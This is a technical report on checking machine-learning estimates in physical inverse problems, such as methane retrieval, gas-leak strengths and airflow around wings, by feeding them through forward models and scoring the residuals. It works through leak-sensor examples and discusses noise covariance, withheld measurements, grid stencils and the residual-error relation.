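# Using a physical model to detect unreliable machine-learning estimates when the true answer is unknown

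## What the check does and when it can be used

Scientists and engineers use machine learning to infer causes from measurements, such as the amount of methane in the air from a satellite's light spectra, or the strength of a leak from a few gas sensors. They also use it to predict whole physical fields, such as the airflow around a wing. In this report, an estimator is a trained model of either kind. Estimators are fast, but they return an answer for any input, and the answer itself doesn't show whether it is right.

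A physical check catches some wrong machine-learning estimates even when the true answer is unknown. It relies on a forward model, a physical calculation of the measurements that given causes should produce. The user runs the estimate through the forward model and compares the result with what the instruments recorded. A large mismatch means there is an error in the estimate, the physics or the instruments.

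### Why estimators go wrong without warning

An estimator learns from examples, and what it learns holds for inputs like them. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an estimator meets in use and the ones it trained on. Gognadze, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026) documented a case in *Machine-Learning Emulation of Satellite Greenhouse Gas Retrievals*. They trained four kinds of model on spectra that the greenhouse-gas satellite GOSAT recorded in 2020, then tested them on later years. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy of a simple linear model fell only slightly for carbon dioxide but quickly for methane. The other models showed similar patterns.

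Each spectrum comes with a prior guess of the methane level. In the 2020 data, the right answer was always close to that guess plus a nearly constant correction, so the linear model learned the constant. After 2020, the gap between the guess and the right answer widened, and the model underestimated methane by more and more. A test on held-out data from 2020 would not have revealed the problem.

Gognadze and colleagues could measure the decline because the slow conventional algorithm had also processed the later spectra. Someone who installs the fast model to replace the slow algorithm can't make that comparison. They also lack the ground truth, which is the correct value of the quantity being estimated. Researchers who study gas leaks obtain it by staging leaks. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Real-Time Gas Emission Inversion* (2025) tested its method on controlled methane releases at the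 Chilbolton Observatory in England, where the team knew each source's location and rate. At a working gas site, sensors are installed because nobody knows the locations and rates.

### The four steps

Kang, Kyritsis and Liatsis (2022), in *Self-Validated Physics-Embedding Network*, describe the check in a form that applies to most problems. They call computing observations from causes the forward problem, and inferring causes from observations the inverse problem. For example, the temperature and concentration of a gas cloud determine the spectrum of light it absorbs. Inferring the temperature and concentration from the spectrum is harder, because several different clouds may fit one spectrum. The estimator, g, makes this inference. The forward model, F, then checks the estimate by computing the spectrum that such a cloud would produce.

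1. Feed the measurements y to the estimator, which returns an estimate x̂ = g(y).
2. Run the forward model on the estimate to get the readings it implies, F(x̂).
3. Subtract these from the real readings. The difference, r = y − F(x̂), is the data residual.
4. Reduce r to a single number, for instance its length, and flag the case if that number exceeds a threshold.

The list does not include ground truth. Kang and colleagues applied the scheme to absorption spectra and jet engine design, and accepted an estimate only when its error score fell below the threshold.

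Anyone with a trustworthy F could often do without the estimator, but this would take more computation. The conventional GOSAT algorithm searches for the atmosphere that best explains each spectrum, and at every stage of the search it repeats a demanding calculation of how light travels through the air, which the check needs only once.

Some estimators return a spread of plausible answers instead of a single one. The check is then called a posterior predictive check. The user draws many answers from the spread, simulates the measurements for each, and sees whether the real measurement looks typical of the simulated ones. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this check has a practical advantage because it works on the one real observation the user cares about, while the usual calibration tests need simulated cases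 with known answers. However, passing the check proves little by itself. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that an estimator whose spread has collapsed onto the single best-fitting answer could pass perfectly while badly overstating its certainty.

Early evidence suggests that the mismatch can help predict the error. In *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) took a network that sharpens blurred photographs, blurred its output again with the forward model, fed the result back into the network, and ran this loop five times. A simple regression then predicted the network's actual error from the first mismatch and how later mismatches grew or shrank. It explained 97% of the variation in error on images with the kind of noise used to fit it, and 81% on images with a different kind. The trial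 was narrow, since all of those images came from one test scene.

### Two leaks and three sensors

A small invented example makes the steps concrete. Two gas leaks of unknown strengths s1 and s2 reach three sensors, and each sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

- reading 1 = 1.0 s1 + 0.9 s2 + noise
- reading 2 = 0.9 s1 + 1.0 s2 + noise
- reading 3 = 1.0 s1 + 1.0 s2 + noise

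In matrix form this is y = As + noise, where the rows of A are (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (1, 1). The forward model is multiplication by A. Real monitoring systems have the same structure, with more sensors and more possible sources. For example, *A Bayesian hierarchical model for methane emission source apportionment* (2025) treats the readings of ten sensors as a weighted sum of the concentrations that an atmospheric model predicts for each possible source.

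Suppose both leaks have strength 10. The sensors would read 19, 19 and 20 without noise, but with noise they read 19.1, 19.1 and 19.9. One estimator returns strengths of (10.1, 9.9), which is close. Another was trained only on leaks of strength 8 or less, so it never learned to give higher estimates and returns (8, 8).

| Sensor | Actual reading | Predicted from (10.1, 9.9) | Residual | Predicted from (8, 8) | Residual |
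|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 19.01 | 0.09 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 18.99 | 0.11 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 20.00 | −0.10 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

The good estimate misses each reading by about one standard deviation of the noise, and the bad one misses each by 39 standard deviations. The length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.17 for the good estimate and 6.8 for the bad one. Noise alone typically produces a length of about 0.17, so a provisional threshold of twice that, 0.35, accepts the good estimate and flags the bad one.

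The good estimate has a nonzero residual, and so does the exact truth, (10, 10). The residual of a correct estimate is called the residual floor. Here it comes only from noise, but in practice coarse grids and simplified physics add to it. Both leaks in the example reach every sensor almost equally, so an error that moves strength from one leak to the other barely changes the predicted readings, and the check can easily miss it.

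Scientists judged answers by how well they reproduce the data long before machine learning. Astronomers calculate chi-squared by dividing each residual by its noise level, squaring the results and adding them up. For a good linear fit, chi-squared should be near the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters, as *Error estimation in astronomy* (2010) explains. In *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010) warned against using this expected value for nonlinear models and noted how much chi-squared fluctuates in small data sets. Satellite navigation uses a similar check. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes receivers that fix a position from four satellites and use a fifth to detect a large error.

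### Checking a predicted field against its equations

Some estimators predict a field when there are no measurements to compare it with. For example, an engineer might supply a new wing shape and a wind speed, and get back the air's velocity and pressure at every point of a grid. The prediction can still be tested, because real air obeys known equations. The equation residual is the amount by which the predicted field fails to satisfy them.

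Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, built such a check for two-dimensional flow around wing sections. Write u and v for the horizontal and vertical velocity, p for pressure divided by density, and ν for the effective viscosity, which includes the effect of turbulence. The check computes, at each grid point,

r_c = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y

r_x = u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − ν∇²u

and a matching r_y for the vertical direction. The first line measures whether as much air leaves a small region as enters it. The second measures whether the air's change of speed agrees with the forces on it. Both should be near zero. The estimator predicts every quantity in them apart from the air's own known viscosity, so the test needs neither a sensor nor a reference solution. Over the test set of simulated wing flows, the average residual picked out the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of about 0.9.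 (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, and 0.5 is chance.)

That is a useful signal, but a wrong estimate can still have a low equation residual. Air that flows in a straight line at constant speed, as though the wing were not there, satisfies both equations exactly. Jabbary and Ghanavati therefore call a low residual "necessary but not sufficient", and they add a penalty for air that moves at the wing's surface, where it should be still. A data residual would catch this kind of error because it compares the estimate with what was observed on a particular occasion. The equation residual tests only whether the field is physically possible, so boundary conditions are needed to tie the estimate to the specific case.

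*Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned equation solvers, recommends using checks of this kind to decide when to refine a prediction or fall back on another method. The survey's reason is that a solver that does well near its training conditions may fail without explicit warning when conditions change, as the methane case illustrates.

### Unusual input, wrong estimate, wrong physics

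A machine-learning model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, yet people who build monitors for these models often treat a test for unusual inputs as a test for wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that very good scores at detecting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards incorrect predictions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also separate unusual inputs from incorrect outputs in their framework, which comes from work on systems that find the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image.

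Physics has many cases where a model remains accurate on inputs unlike its training data. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested large pretrained models outside their training conditions in two ways, changing the scale of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting state. Depending on the equation and the type of change, the error rose sharply, stayed level or fell. In the leak example, two leaks of strength 12 would be outside the range of an estimator trained on leaks up to 8. If it had learned the linear relation properly, its estimates would still be right and the residual would be small.

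Unusual inputs are also hard to detect from a model's internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A standard detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Models that estimate physical quantities are not classifiers, but they are likely to have the same problem, because they also need not learn distinctions that their training doesn't reward.

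The residual avoids this problem by testing the output, but it introduces another ambiguity because the output passes through a physical model that may be wrong. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) defines such model misspecification as a mismatch between the data the real system produces and the data the assumed model would produce. The paper distinguishes it from a simulation gap, where the physics may be right but the training simulations were too few to cover the data encountered in practice.

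If the wind at the gas site changes and A no longer describes it, even the correct strengths leave a large residual. An alarm alone therefore can't show whether A or the estimator is wrong, and both may be. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that a converged classical sampling algorithm still gives the correct answer for the model it assumes, even if that model is poor. A trained estimator can fail to give even that answer when the data are unlike the simulations it was trained on.

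### Conditions for use

The forward model must be more reliable than the estimator. Even standard formulas are reliable only under certain conditions. The Gaussian plume, a common description of drifting gas, assumes steady, uniform wind over open ground and long averaging times, so measurements taken over a few gusty seconds among storage tanks would not match its predictions, however good the estimate. Some teams replace the physical calculation with a second trained network to save time. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (2025) does this, and acknowledges that even a perfect estimate may then not reproduce the measurements exactly, because the forward network has errors of its own. The two networks could also fail on the same cases under distribution shift.

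The estimate must also contain every input the forward model needs. To simulate a GOSAT spectrum, the conventional algorithm uses carbon dioxide and methane in 15 layers of the atmosphere, along with aerosols, clouds, surface pressure and other inputs. A fast model that returns only the average methane in the column leaves most of these out. Its users would have to get the missing inputs elsewhere, and errors in them would affect the residual.

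The check works only if the noise level is known or can be measured, for example from repeated readings under steady conditions. In the leak example, the bad estimate stood out because its residual was 3.9 per sensor, far above the noise of 0.1. With noise of 4 per sensor, the same residual would be unremarkable.

Finally, the check requires enough measurements to constrain the answer. Sensor 3 measures only the sum of the two leaks, so its reading is the same for (10, 10), (15, 5) and (20, 0). With sensor 1 or sensor 2 added, only one pair of strengths fits the noiseless readings. Satellite navigation has a stricter requirement. A receiver calculates its position by fitting the satellite signals, and it can fit four signals exactly even when one is faulty, so it needs a fifth to reveal the fault. A trained estimator does not calculate its answer by fitting the current readings, so sensors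 1 and 2 alone would expose the estimate (8, 8). The third sensor makes it possible to detect a failed instrument. If sensor 1 drifts, some pair of strengths will still match sensors 1 and 2 exactly, but that pair will no longer agree with sensor 3.

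## Computing the residual

The plain length of the residual separated the good leak estimate from the bad one because all three sensors had the same noise level and independent errors. Real instruments differ in precision, and their errors are often correlated. A score that ignores this will flag ordinary noise from an imprecise sensor and miss a small but significant mismatch on a precise one.

### Scoring a data residual

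The noise covariance, Σ, is a matrix that describes the noise in all the readings at once. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual readings, and the other entries give the extent to which two readings err together. With r = y − F(x̂) as before, the score is

S = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Programmers usually avoid inverting Σ. They factor it as Σ = CCᵀ, solve Cz = r for z, and add up the squares of z's entries to get S. The entries are the mismatches with their correlation removed, measured in standard deviations. If the noise is independent, each entry is r_i divided by the noise level σ_i, and S is the chi-squared that astronomers use. In that case, the two leak estimates score 3.02 and 4,563. For the true strengths, S averages m, the number of readings, and with Gaussian noise its standard deviation is √(2m). A correct answer checked against three sensors should therefore score about 3,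 with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

Correlation can change the score a great deal. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 share a power supply, so their noise has a correlation of 0.9. If both readings exceed the prediction by 0.2, the pair scores 4.2, because a shared supply tends to shift both readings together. If one reading is 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low, the pair scores 80. Treating the noise as independent would give 8 in both cases.

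Some recordings include a stretch that contains only noise. In *Reliability-calibrated deep residual full-waveform inversion using geometry-invariant physics encoding*, Kumar, Tripathi and Behera (2026) simulated a seismic survey at sea, in which receivers record the waves from a series of artificial shots. No signal can reach a receiver before the direct wave through the water, so they estimated the noise from the part of the recording before that wave arrives.

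Reporting √(S/m) helps compare cases with different numbers of readings. This value is about 1 when the mismatch is as large as the noise. *Dual Ascent Diffusion for Inverse Problems* (2025) instead subtracts the expected noise energy from the squared residual, so that a faithful estimate scores near zero. A strongly negative score is also a warning, because it means the estimate matches the noisy readings much more closely than the true answer would and has probably fitted some of the noise.

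### Testing the distribution of the residuals

A sum of squares measures only the total size of the mismatch. Suppose 100 sensors, each with noise of 0.1, all read 0.1 more than the forward model predicts. Then S is 100, which is its expected value, but random noise would almost never shift every reading by the same amount in the same direction.

Webber and Reader (2025), in *Distributional Consistency Loss*, proposed a measure that picks up such cases:

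1. For each reading, find its percentile p_i, the probability that noise around the predicted value would give a reading no higher than the actual one. For Gaussian noise, p_i = Φ(r_i/σ_i), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. Stretch the ends of the scale with q_i = ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)).
3. Sort the q_i and pair them with sorted random draws u_i from the logistic distribution, which the q_i should follow if the estimate and the noise model are right.
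4. Average the differences |q_i − u_i|.

The percentiles of a correct estimate spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in the example of the 100 sensors, they all equal 0.84. Percentiles cluster near 0 and 1 when the estimate fits badly, and around 0.5 when it has fitted the noise. Webber and Reader designed the measure to replace squared error as an objective for reconstructing images. Squared error is lowest when the reconstruction reproduces the noise. The same calculation can score a finished estimate.

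For gross errors the choice hardly matters, since q_i grows roughly as half the square of the mismatch in standard deviations. It does cause a rounding problem, though. The bad leak estimate misses by 39 standard deviations, so a computer rounds its percentile to exactly 1 and q_i becomes infinite. Webber and Reader give approximations that avoid this.

The measure needs a known noise distribution and many independent readings. An image or a long recording can supply enough readings, but three gas sensors can't. The measure can also miss errors. If an image estimate equals the truth plus twice the noise, its residual is the noise with the sign reversed, which looks exactly like noise, so both this measure and the sum of squares accept the estimate. The sum of squares is the practical choice when there are few readings. With thousands, it is worth computing both and also plotting the residuals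 by position, because sorting them discards any pattern in their positions.

### Withholding measurements from the estimator

An estimate can match the readings it was computed from and still be wrong. Suppose an estimator receives readings only from sensors 1 and 2 and returns the leak strengths that reproduce them exactly, about 10.05 for each leak. The residual on those two sensors is zero whatever they read, so only sensor 3 can test the estimate. The estimate implies a reading of 20.105 at sensor 3, but the actual reading was 19.9, so the residual is −0.205.

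The yardstick for a withheld reading must be wider than its own noise, because noise in the other readings has already shifted the estimate. For a linear forward model, the expected covariance of the withheld residual is

Σ_w + A_w P A_wᵀ

where Σ_w is the noise covariance of the withheld readings, A_w holds the rows of the forward model that predict them, and P is the covariance of the estimate's error when the estimator works properly. For sensor 3 this gives a standard deviation of 0.125 instead of 0.1. The mismatch is 1.6 standard deviations, which is unremarkable.

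Withholding some measurements from the estimator matters most when it is designed to match its inputs. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) distinguishes false features that contradict the measurements from those that fit the measurements but are not justified by them alone. A residual computed on the measurements the estimator used can reveal only the first kind, but withheld measurements can reveal the second if the false feature would change them.

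In *Structure-dependent failure modes of neural priors in acoustic full-waveform inversion*, Yu, Liu and Cai (2026) inferred maps of underground wave speed from three simulated shots and withheld two others. In one run, the residual was 1.18 times the noise level on the shots used, which is close to ideal, but 11.14 times the noise level on the withheld shots. The map's typical error was 511 metres per second, worse than the 440 of the blurred map the run started from. Their method fits each survey by repeated simulation, whereas a trained estimator produces its estimate in one pass, but any estimator that fits its input closely could fail in the same way.

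An estimate that fits withheld data better can still be less accurate. When Yu and colleagues began the fit at low frequencies, the same method had an error of 342 metres per second and a withheld residual of 2.01. A conventional method had a lower withheld residual, 1.74, but a larger error, 413 metres per second. *Data-driven Smooth-to-hard Spectral Regularization for General Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a corresponding theoretical result, that a withheld-data score limits the error only under a stability condition. Roughly, errors of the relevant kind must change the withheld readings enough.

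Withholding measurements also has a drawback. *Unsupervised Learning From Incomplete Measurements for Inverse Problems* (2022) points out that a network which receives only part of a measurement has a harder problem to solve, and that networks often fail to generalise to more measurements than they trained on. A team that plans to withhold sensors should therefore train the estimator on the reduced set. The team could instead rerun the recovery on all the measurements afterwards, as *Data-driven Smooth-to-hard Spectral Regularization for General Linear Inverse Problems* suggests for choosing settings. The withheld score then applies to the earlier estimate and supports the final one only indirectly. If the team also uses the withheld readings to choose the best of several estimates, the best score will tend to be too favourable, and the alarm needs fresh readings.

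The best readings to withhold are measurements of the same causes from different positions, such as every second shot in a seismic survey. When there is only one image, *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) splits the noisy measurement y into two versions whose noise is independent. With Gaussian noise, the user draws artificial noise w with the same covariance as the real noise, then forms y + w and y − w. The user gives one version to the estimator and scores its answer on the other. Each version has twice the noise variance of the original. The split can reveal that an estimator has fitted noise, but both versions record the same view, so it cannot reveal errors in the estimate that have no effect on the measurement from that view.

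### Computing derivatives on a grid

An equation residual starts from a predicted field on a grid, and the first task is to compute its derivatives. With grid spacing h, the standard approximations are

∂u/∂x ≈ (u_{i+1,j} − u_{i−1,j}) / 2h

∇²u ≈ (u_{i+1,j} + u_{i−1,j} + u_{i,j+1} + u_{i,j−1} − 4u_{i,j}) / h²

The software computes the residual by applying small patterns of weights, called stencils, at every grid point. This is a convolution, the core operation in image-recognition networks, and machine-learning libraries run it very fast. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) computed residuals this way in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* and measured a thousandfold speed-up over a plain NumPy version on an ordinary processor. The method needs only the estimator's output, so it works with any architecture, but the grid must be regular.

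For a linear equation, such as the one for heat flow, the user can add the stencils together and compute the whole residual in one convolution. The flow equations contain products such as u ∂u/∂x, so the software has to compute the derivatives first and multiply afterwards. Write δ_x and δ_y for the central differences and δ² for the five-point stencil. These take the place of the derivatives in the continuity residual r_c and the horizontal momentum residual r_x, and the vertical momentum residual is

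r_y = u δ_x v + v δ_y v + δ_y p − ν δ²v

In the wing flows that Jabbary and Ghanavati studied, turbulence supplied about 84% of the viscosity ν. A poor prediction of the turbulent part can raise the residual even where velocity and pressure are right. Their residual formula also omits a term for how viscosity varies in space, which is one reason the residual of a correct field isn't exactly zero.

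The grid also introduces error. For u = x³ at x = 1, the true slope is 3, but the central difference gives 3.01 with a spacing of 0.1 and 3.0025 with a spacing of 0.05, so halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter. Fields that change over time also need a time derivative, which Gopakumar and colleagues found harder to compute accurately because the estimator predicts at fixed time steps that the user can't refine.

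They suggest measuring the effect by running the same stencils on a trusted simulation. Any residual there is part of the residual floor. Jabbary and Ghanavati did this for 200 reference solutions, whose residuals averaged 0.19 on a scale where a uniform stream of air scores 0.

### Boundaries and scale

Stencils are unreliable at a solid surface. In a cell next to the wing, a central difference takes one of its values from inside the wing, where the velocity is zero, and the jump creates a large residual even in a correct field. Jabbary and Ghanavati therefore leave out the solid and the ring of cells that touch it. As a result, the residual can't detect errors right beside the wing, where they tend to concentrate in fast flow.

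A separate boundary residual covers part of the gap. One term penalises moving air near the wall, with weight exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance to the wall and ℓ is about three cells. A second term penalises any departure from the incoming wind at the outer edge of the grid. Gopakumar and colleagues also give the boundary condition its own residual and error bounds. They don't check the starting state, because their estimator takes it as an input rather than predicting it.

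Boundary terms help only if the grid is fine enough. On the 128 × 128 grid used in the wing tests, the layer of slowed air at the wing's surface is thinner than one cell. The reference solutions therefore violated the wall condition slightly more than a uniform stream with no wing in it, with mean-square errors of 0.0073 and 0.0053 respectively. The wall term was meant to penalize such a stream more than a correct solution, and in these tests it did not.

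The residuals must also be comparable between cases. The continuity residual has units of velocity divided by length, and the momentum residuals have units of velocity squared divided by length. Doubling the wind speed thus doubles the first and quadruples the others for predictions of equal quality. With U for the wind speed and L for the wing's length from front to back, a consistent score is

R = √( mean of [ (r_c L/U)² + (r_x L/U²)² + (r_y L/U²)² ] )

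where the mean runs over the cells that contain air. For their map of trustworthy regions, Jabbary and Ghanavati instead combine the raw residuals and divide by U²/L + U/L. That adds quantities with different units, so the weight of each equation depends on whether the user works in metres or feet. Dividing a field by its own largest residual would be worse, since a field that is bad everywhere would then look like one that is good everywhere.

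An average can hide a severe error in a small region. To catch such errors, Gopakumar and colleagues divide the residual in each cell by its spread across many predictions and take the largest value in the field.

### Repeating the cycle

The mismatch after one pass through the forward model depends on the estimate and on the noise in the original measurement. Huang and colleagues extract more information by repeating the loop. Starting from x̂₀ = g(y), cycle n computes

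y_n = F(x̂_{n−1}), x̂_n = g(y_n)

The quantity to compute is the change from one estimate to the next, Δ_n = ‖x̂_n − x̂_{n−1}‖. Under two assumptions, this change has an upper bound proportional to the unknown error e = ‖x̂₀ − x‖, where x is the true answer.

- The network is unbiased: g(F(x)) = x for every possible truth x, so the estimator recovers the truth exactly from noiseless measurements.
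- The cycle is Lipschitz continuous near the truth: ‖g(F(a)) − g(F(b))‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for some constant L (a different L from the wing's length). One pass can stretch the distance between two estimates by at most a factor of L.

The derivation takes two steps. Because g(F(x)) = x, the first change splits into two parts:

x̂₁ − x̂₀ = [g(F(x̂₀)) − g(F(x))] + [x − x̂₀]

The first bracket has length at most Le, by Lipschitz continuity, and the second has length e. So Δ₁ ≤ (L + 1)e. Every further cycle multiplies the change by at most L, which gives

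Δ_n ≤ Lⁿ⁻¹(L + 1)e

If the assumptions hold, a large change proves that the error is large, but a small change does not prove that the error is small unless L is below 1. In that case Δ₁ ≥ (1 − L)e, so with L = 0.5, for instance, the error lies between 0.67 and 2 times the first change. L can be below 1 only in a region that contains at most one possible truth, because two possible truths would both return to themselves after a cycle and the distance between them would not shrink.

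Huang and colleagues do not need to know L. The bounds grow or shrink exponentially with n, so they fit the observed changes to

Δ_n ≈ kⁿε + b

where ε is the term for uncertainty, b the term for bias, and k describes how robust the estimator is to repeated passes. Suppose the changes are 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so b = 0.5, k = 0.5 and ε = 8. The nonzero b means that the estimates keep drifting by about 0.5 per cycle, even though the simulated measurements contain no noise.

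They make the same fit to the changes in the simulated measurements, but leave out the first change, ‖y₁ − y‖, because noise in the real measurement affects it directly. This change is the ordinary data residual, and their error regression includes it as a separate term alongside the two uncertainty terms and the two bias terms.

The ordinary residual must stay because, in the leak example, only that first mismatch reveals the error. The bad estimate, (8, 8), implies readings within the training range, so the estimator can correctly return (8, 8) again. Every Δ_n is then zero, and so are ε and b. The assumption of an unbiased network has failed, because the estimator does not recover (10, 10) even from noiseless readings.

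The number of cycles must be small because the argument holds only while the estimates stay near the truth. Huang and colleagues used as few as three cycles when increasing image resolution. Three cycles give three changes in the estimate to fit three unknowns, leaving no extra point to reveal a poor fit. Huang and colleagues also warn that the size of the error varies with the kind of image, so a regression that works on one set of similar scenes may not work on another.

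### Cost, and forward models that are themselves learned

The computing time depends mainly on whether the check has to run a simulation. These figures come from different machines, so they are useful only for their order of magnitude.

| Check | What runs | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Equation residual for wing flow (Jabbary and Ghanavati) | Stencils on the predicted field | 1.13 ms, against 3,822 ms for the prediction |
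| Equation residuals for a magnetised plasma (Gopakumar and colleagues) | Stencils for a more complex set of equations | Evaluation rises from 40 s to 82 s |
| Three cycles on a large image (Huang and colleagues) | A simple forward model and a network, repeatedly | 0.71 s |
| Withheld seismic shots (Kumar and colleagues) | Wave simulations for a set of sample maps | About 11 minutes, on a laptop |

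Computing an equation residual is usually fast enough to do for every prediction. Repeated cycles are fast in imaging because the forward model only blurs or shrinks a picture. If the forward model takes minutes, five cycles would take five times as long as one and could cancel the estimator's speed advantage.

A learned forward model removes most of this cost but adds its own error to the residual. If the network F̃ differs from the true physics F by δ, so that F̃(x̂) = F(x̂) + δ(x̂), the user computes

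y − F̃(x̂) = [y − F(x̂)] − δ(x̂)

and can't tell the two parts apart. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* reports both errors on several problems, as fractions of the size of the signal. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, the forward network's own error was 0.017 and a standard estimator's residual was 0.047, so most of the residual came from the estimates. On wave scattering the figures were 0.267 and 0.266, and the residual revealed almost nothing about the estimator.

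The same tests gave a more troubling result on a seismic problem. The forward network's error was 0.225, so the true answers would have had an average residual of about 0.225, yet the simplest estimator's residual was 0.182. This residual must be lower because the estimates partly cancel the forward network's mistakes. Choosing between estimators by their residuals here would therefore favor estimators whose errors cancel those mistakes.

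*Physics-informed waveform inversion using pretrained wavefield neural operators* (2025) found large equation residuals even at the true answer, because its learned model of seismic waves was imperfect. As a remedy, it subtracts a reference residual computed from the starting map and the observed data. This works to the extent that the model's errors are similar for the starting and final maps.

Alternatively, the user can run the learned and physical models side by side on a sample of cases, measure the covariance Σ_F of their differences, and score the residual with Σ + Σ_F in place of Σ. This makes the check less sensitive. If a learned forward model in the leak example had errors of 0.3 per sensor, the combined standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 0.32. The bad estimate would still stand out at 12 standard deviations, but a mismatch of 0.5 would fall from 5 standard deviations to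 1.6 and go undetected. Σ_F also reflects the learned model's errors only on cases like those in the sample, so it may be too small under distribution shift, when the check matters most.

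## How the residual relates to the error

A residual has the units of a sensor reading or a flow equation, but the user wants to know the error in a leak strength or an air speed. When the error is small, calculus relates it to the residual, and this relation explains why some large errors barely raise the residual.

### A floor plus the effect of the error

Let x be the true answer and e = x̂ − x the error in the estimate. Adding and subtracting F(x) splits the data residual in two:

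r = y − F(x̂) = [y − F(x)] − [F(x̂) − F(x)]

The first bracket is the residual floor, r*. The second bracket is the change that the error causes in the predicted readings. If the error is small, this change is close to F′e, where F′ is the matrix of the forward model's slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in reading i per unit change in unknown j. Writing L for −F′ gives

r ≈ r* + Le

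The same expansion holds for an equation residual. There, r* is the residual of the correct field on the user's grid, and L describes how a small change in the field alters the residual. (This L is a matrix, unrelated to the wing length and the Lipschitz constant above.)

In the leak example, the forward model is multiplication by A, so L = −A and the relation is exact. The relation is approximate for the flow equations because, if the predicted velocity is u + ε, the product (u + ε) ∂(u + ε)/∂x contains ε ∂ε/∂x, which L leaves out. When the error is a tenth of the flow speed and varies over similar distances to the flow, the missing term is about a tenth as large as the terms that L includes.

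### Why equal errors can leave unequal residuals

The singular values of L measure how strongly the residual responds to errors in different directions. The largest, σ_max, is the response to an error of length 1 in the most sensitive direction, and the smallest, σ_min, is the response in the least sensitive one. Every error satisfies

σ_min ‖e‖ ≤ ‖Le‖ ≤ σ_max ‖e‖

For the two leaks, the matrix AᵀA has rows (2.81, 2.80) and (2.80, 2.81). Its eigenvalues are 5.61 and 0.01, and the singular values of A are their square roots, 2.37 and 0.1. The larger singular value corresponds to errors that raise both leaks equally. An error of length 1 in this direction (about 0.71 on each leak) shifts the readings by 2.37, or 24 standard deviations of the noise. The smaller one corresponds to errors that raise one leak and lower the other by the same amount. An error of length 1 in that direction shifts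 the readings by 0.1, or one standard deviation.

The bad estimate (8, 8) and another estimate, (12, 8), are both 2 away from the truth on each leak, so both errors have length 2.83. The residual of (8, 8) has length 6.8. The residuals of (12, 8) are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1, with a length of 0.33. This is below the provisional threshold of 0.35, so (12, 8) passes.

Rearranging the inequalities gives limits on the error:

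(‖r‖ − ‖r*‖) / σ_max ≤ ‖e‖ ≤ (‖r‖ + ‖r*‖) / σ_min

The floor in the example has length 0.17, so the error of (8, 8) must lie between 2.8 and 69, and the error of (12, 8) between 0.07 and 5. A large residual proves that the error is large if the user knows the size of the floor, but a small residual proves much less when σ_min is small.

A user can calculate L by automatic differentiation, or by changing each unknown slightly and rerunning the forward model. Because the truth is unavailable, the user has to calculate L at the estimate. The singular values of L depend on the units, so switching from kilograms per hour to grams per second would change them. It therefore helps to divide each reading by its noise level and each unknown by the largest error the user can tolerate. A singular value of 1 then means that a barely tolerable error shifts the readings by one standard deviation of the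 noise, so the check will usually miss it. If a singular value is zero, the check cannot detect errors in that direction at all.

The two kinds of residual are insensitive to different errors. Many forward models smooth their input, as blurring does to a photograph, so errors in fine detail hardly change the data residual. An equation residual contains derivatives, so broad, smooth errors leave it small. For example, a ripple of height 0.01 in the velocity has a maximum slope of 0.63 if its wavelength is 0.1, but only 0.063 if its wavelength is 1.

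### When a wrong answer fits better than the truth

Suppose the noise in the leak example had been +0.1 on sensor 1, −0.1 on sensor 2 and zero on sensor 3. The readings would be 19.1, 18.9 and 20. The strengths (11, 9) would reproduce these readings exactly, while the true strengths, (10, 10), would leave a residual of 0.14.

Jabbary and Ghanavati proved a general version of this for their wing-flow check, which they call the residual-floor theorem. It concerns the equation residual R on the grid, without the wall term, and it assumes that the correct field u* has a nonzero residual r*. The theorem has four parts, each with a short proof:

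1. The correct field does not have the lowest residual. A uniform stream has a residual of zero, which is less than ‖r*‖.
2. Small changes to the correct field can usually lower its residual. The gradient of ½‖R‖² at u* is Lᵀr*, so the correct field is not even a local minimum unless Lᵀr* happens to be zero.
3. Making the residual as small as possible leaves an error. In the linear approximation, the smallest error that minimises ‖r* + Le‖ is −L⁺r*, where the pseudoinverse L⁺ reverses L in every direction that affects the residual. Its length is at most ‖r*‖/σ_min, with σ_min now the smallest nonzero singular value.
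4. From some starting points, a step that lowers the residual raises the error. This happens when (Le)·r* < −‖Le‖², which means that the effect of the error is cancelling part of the floor.

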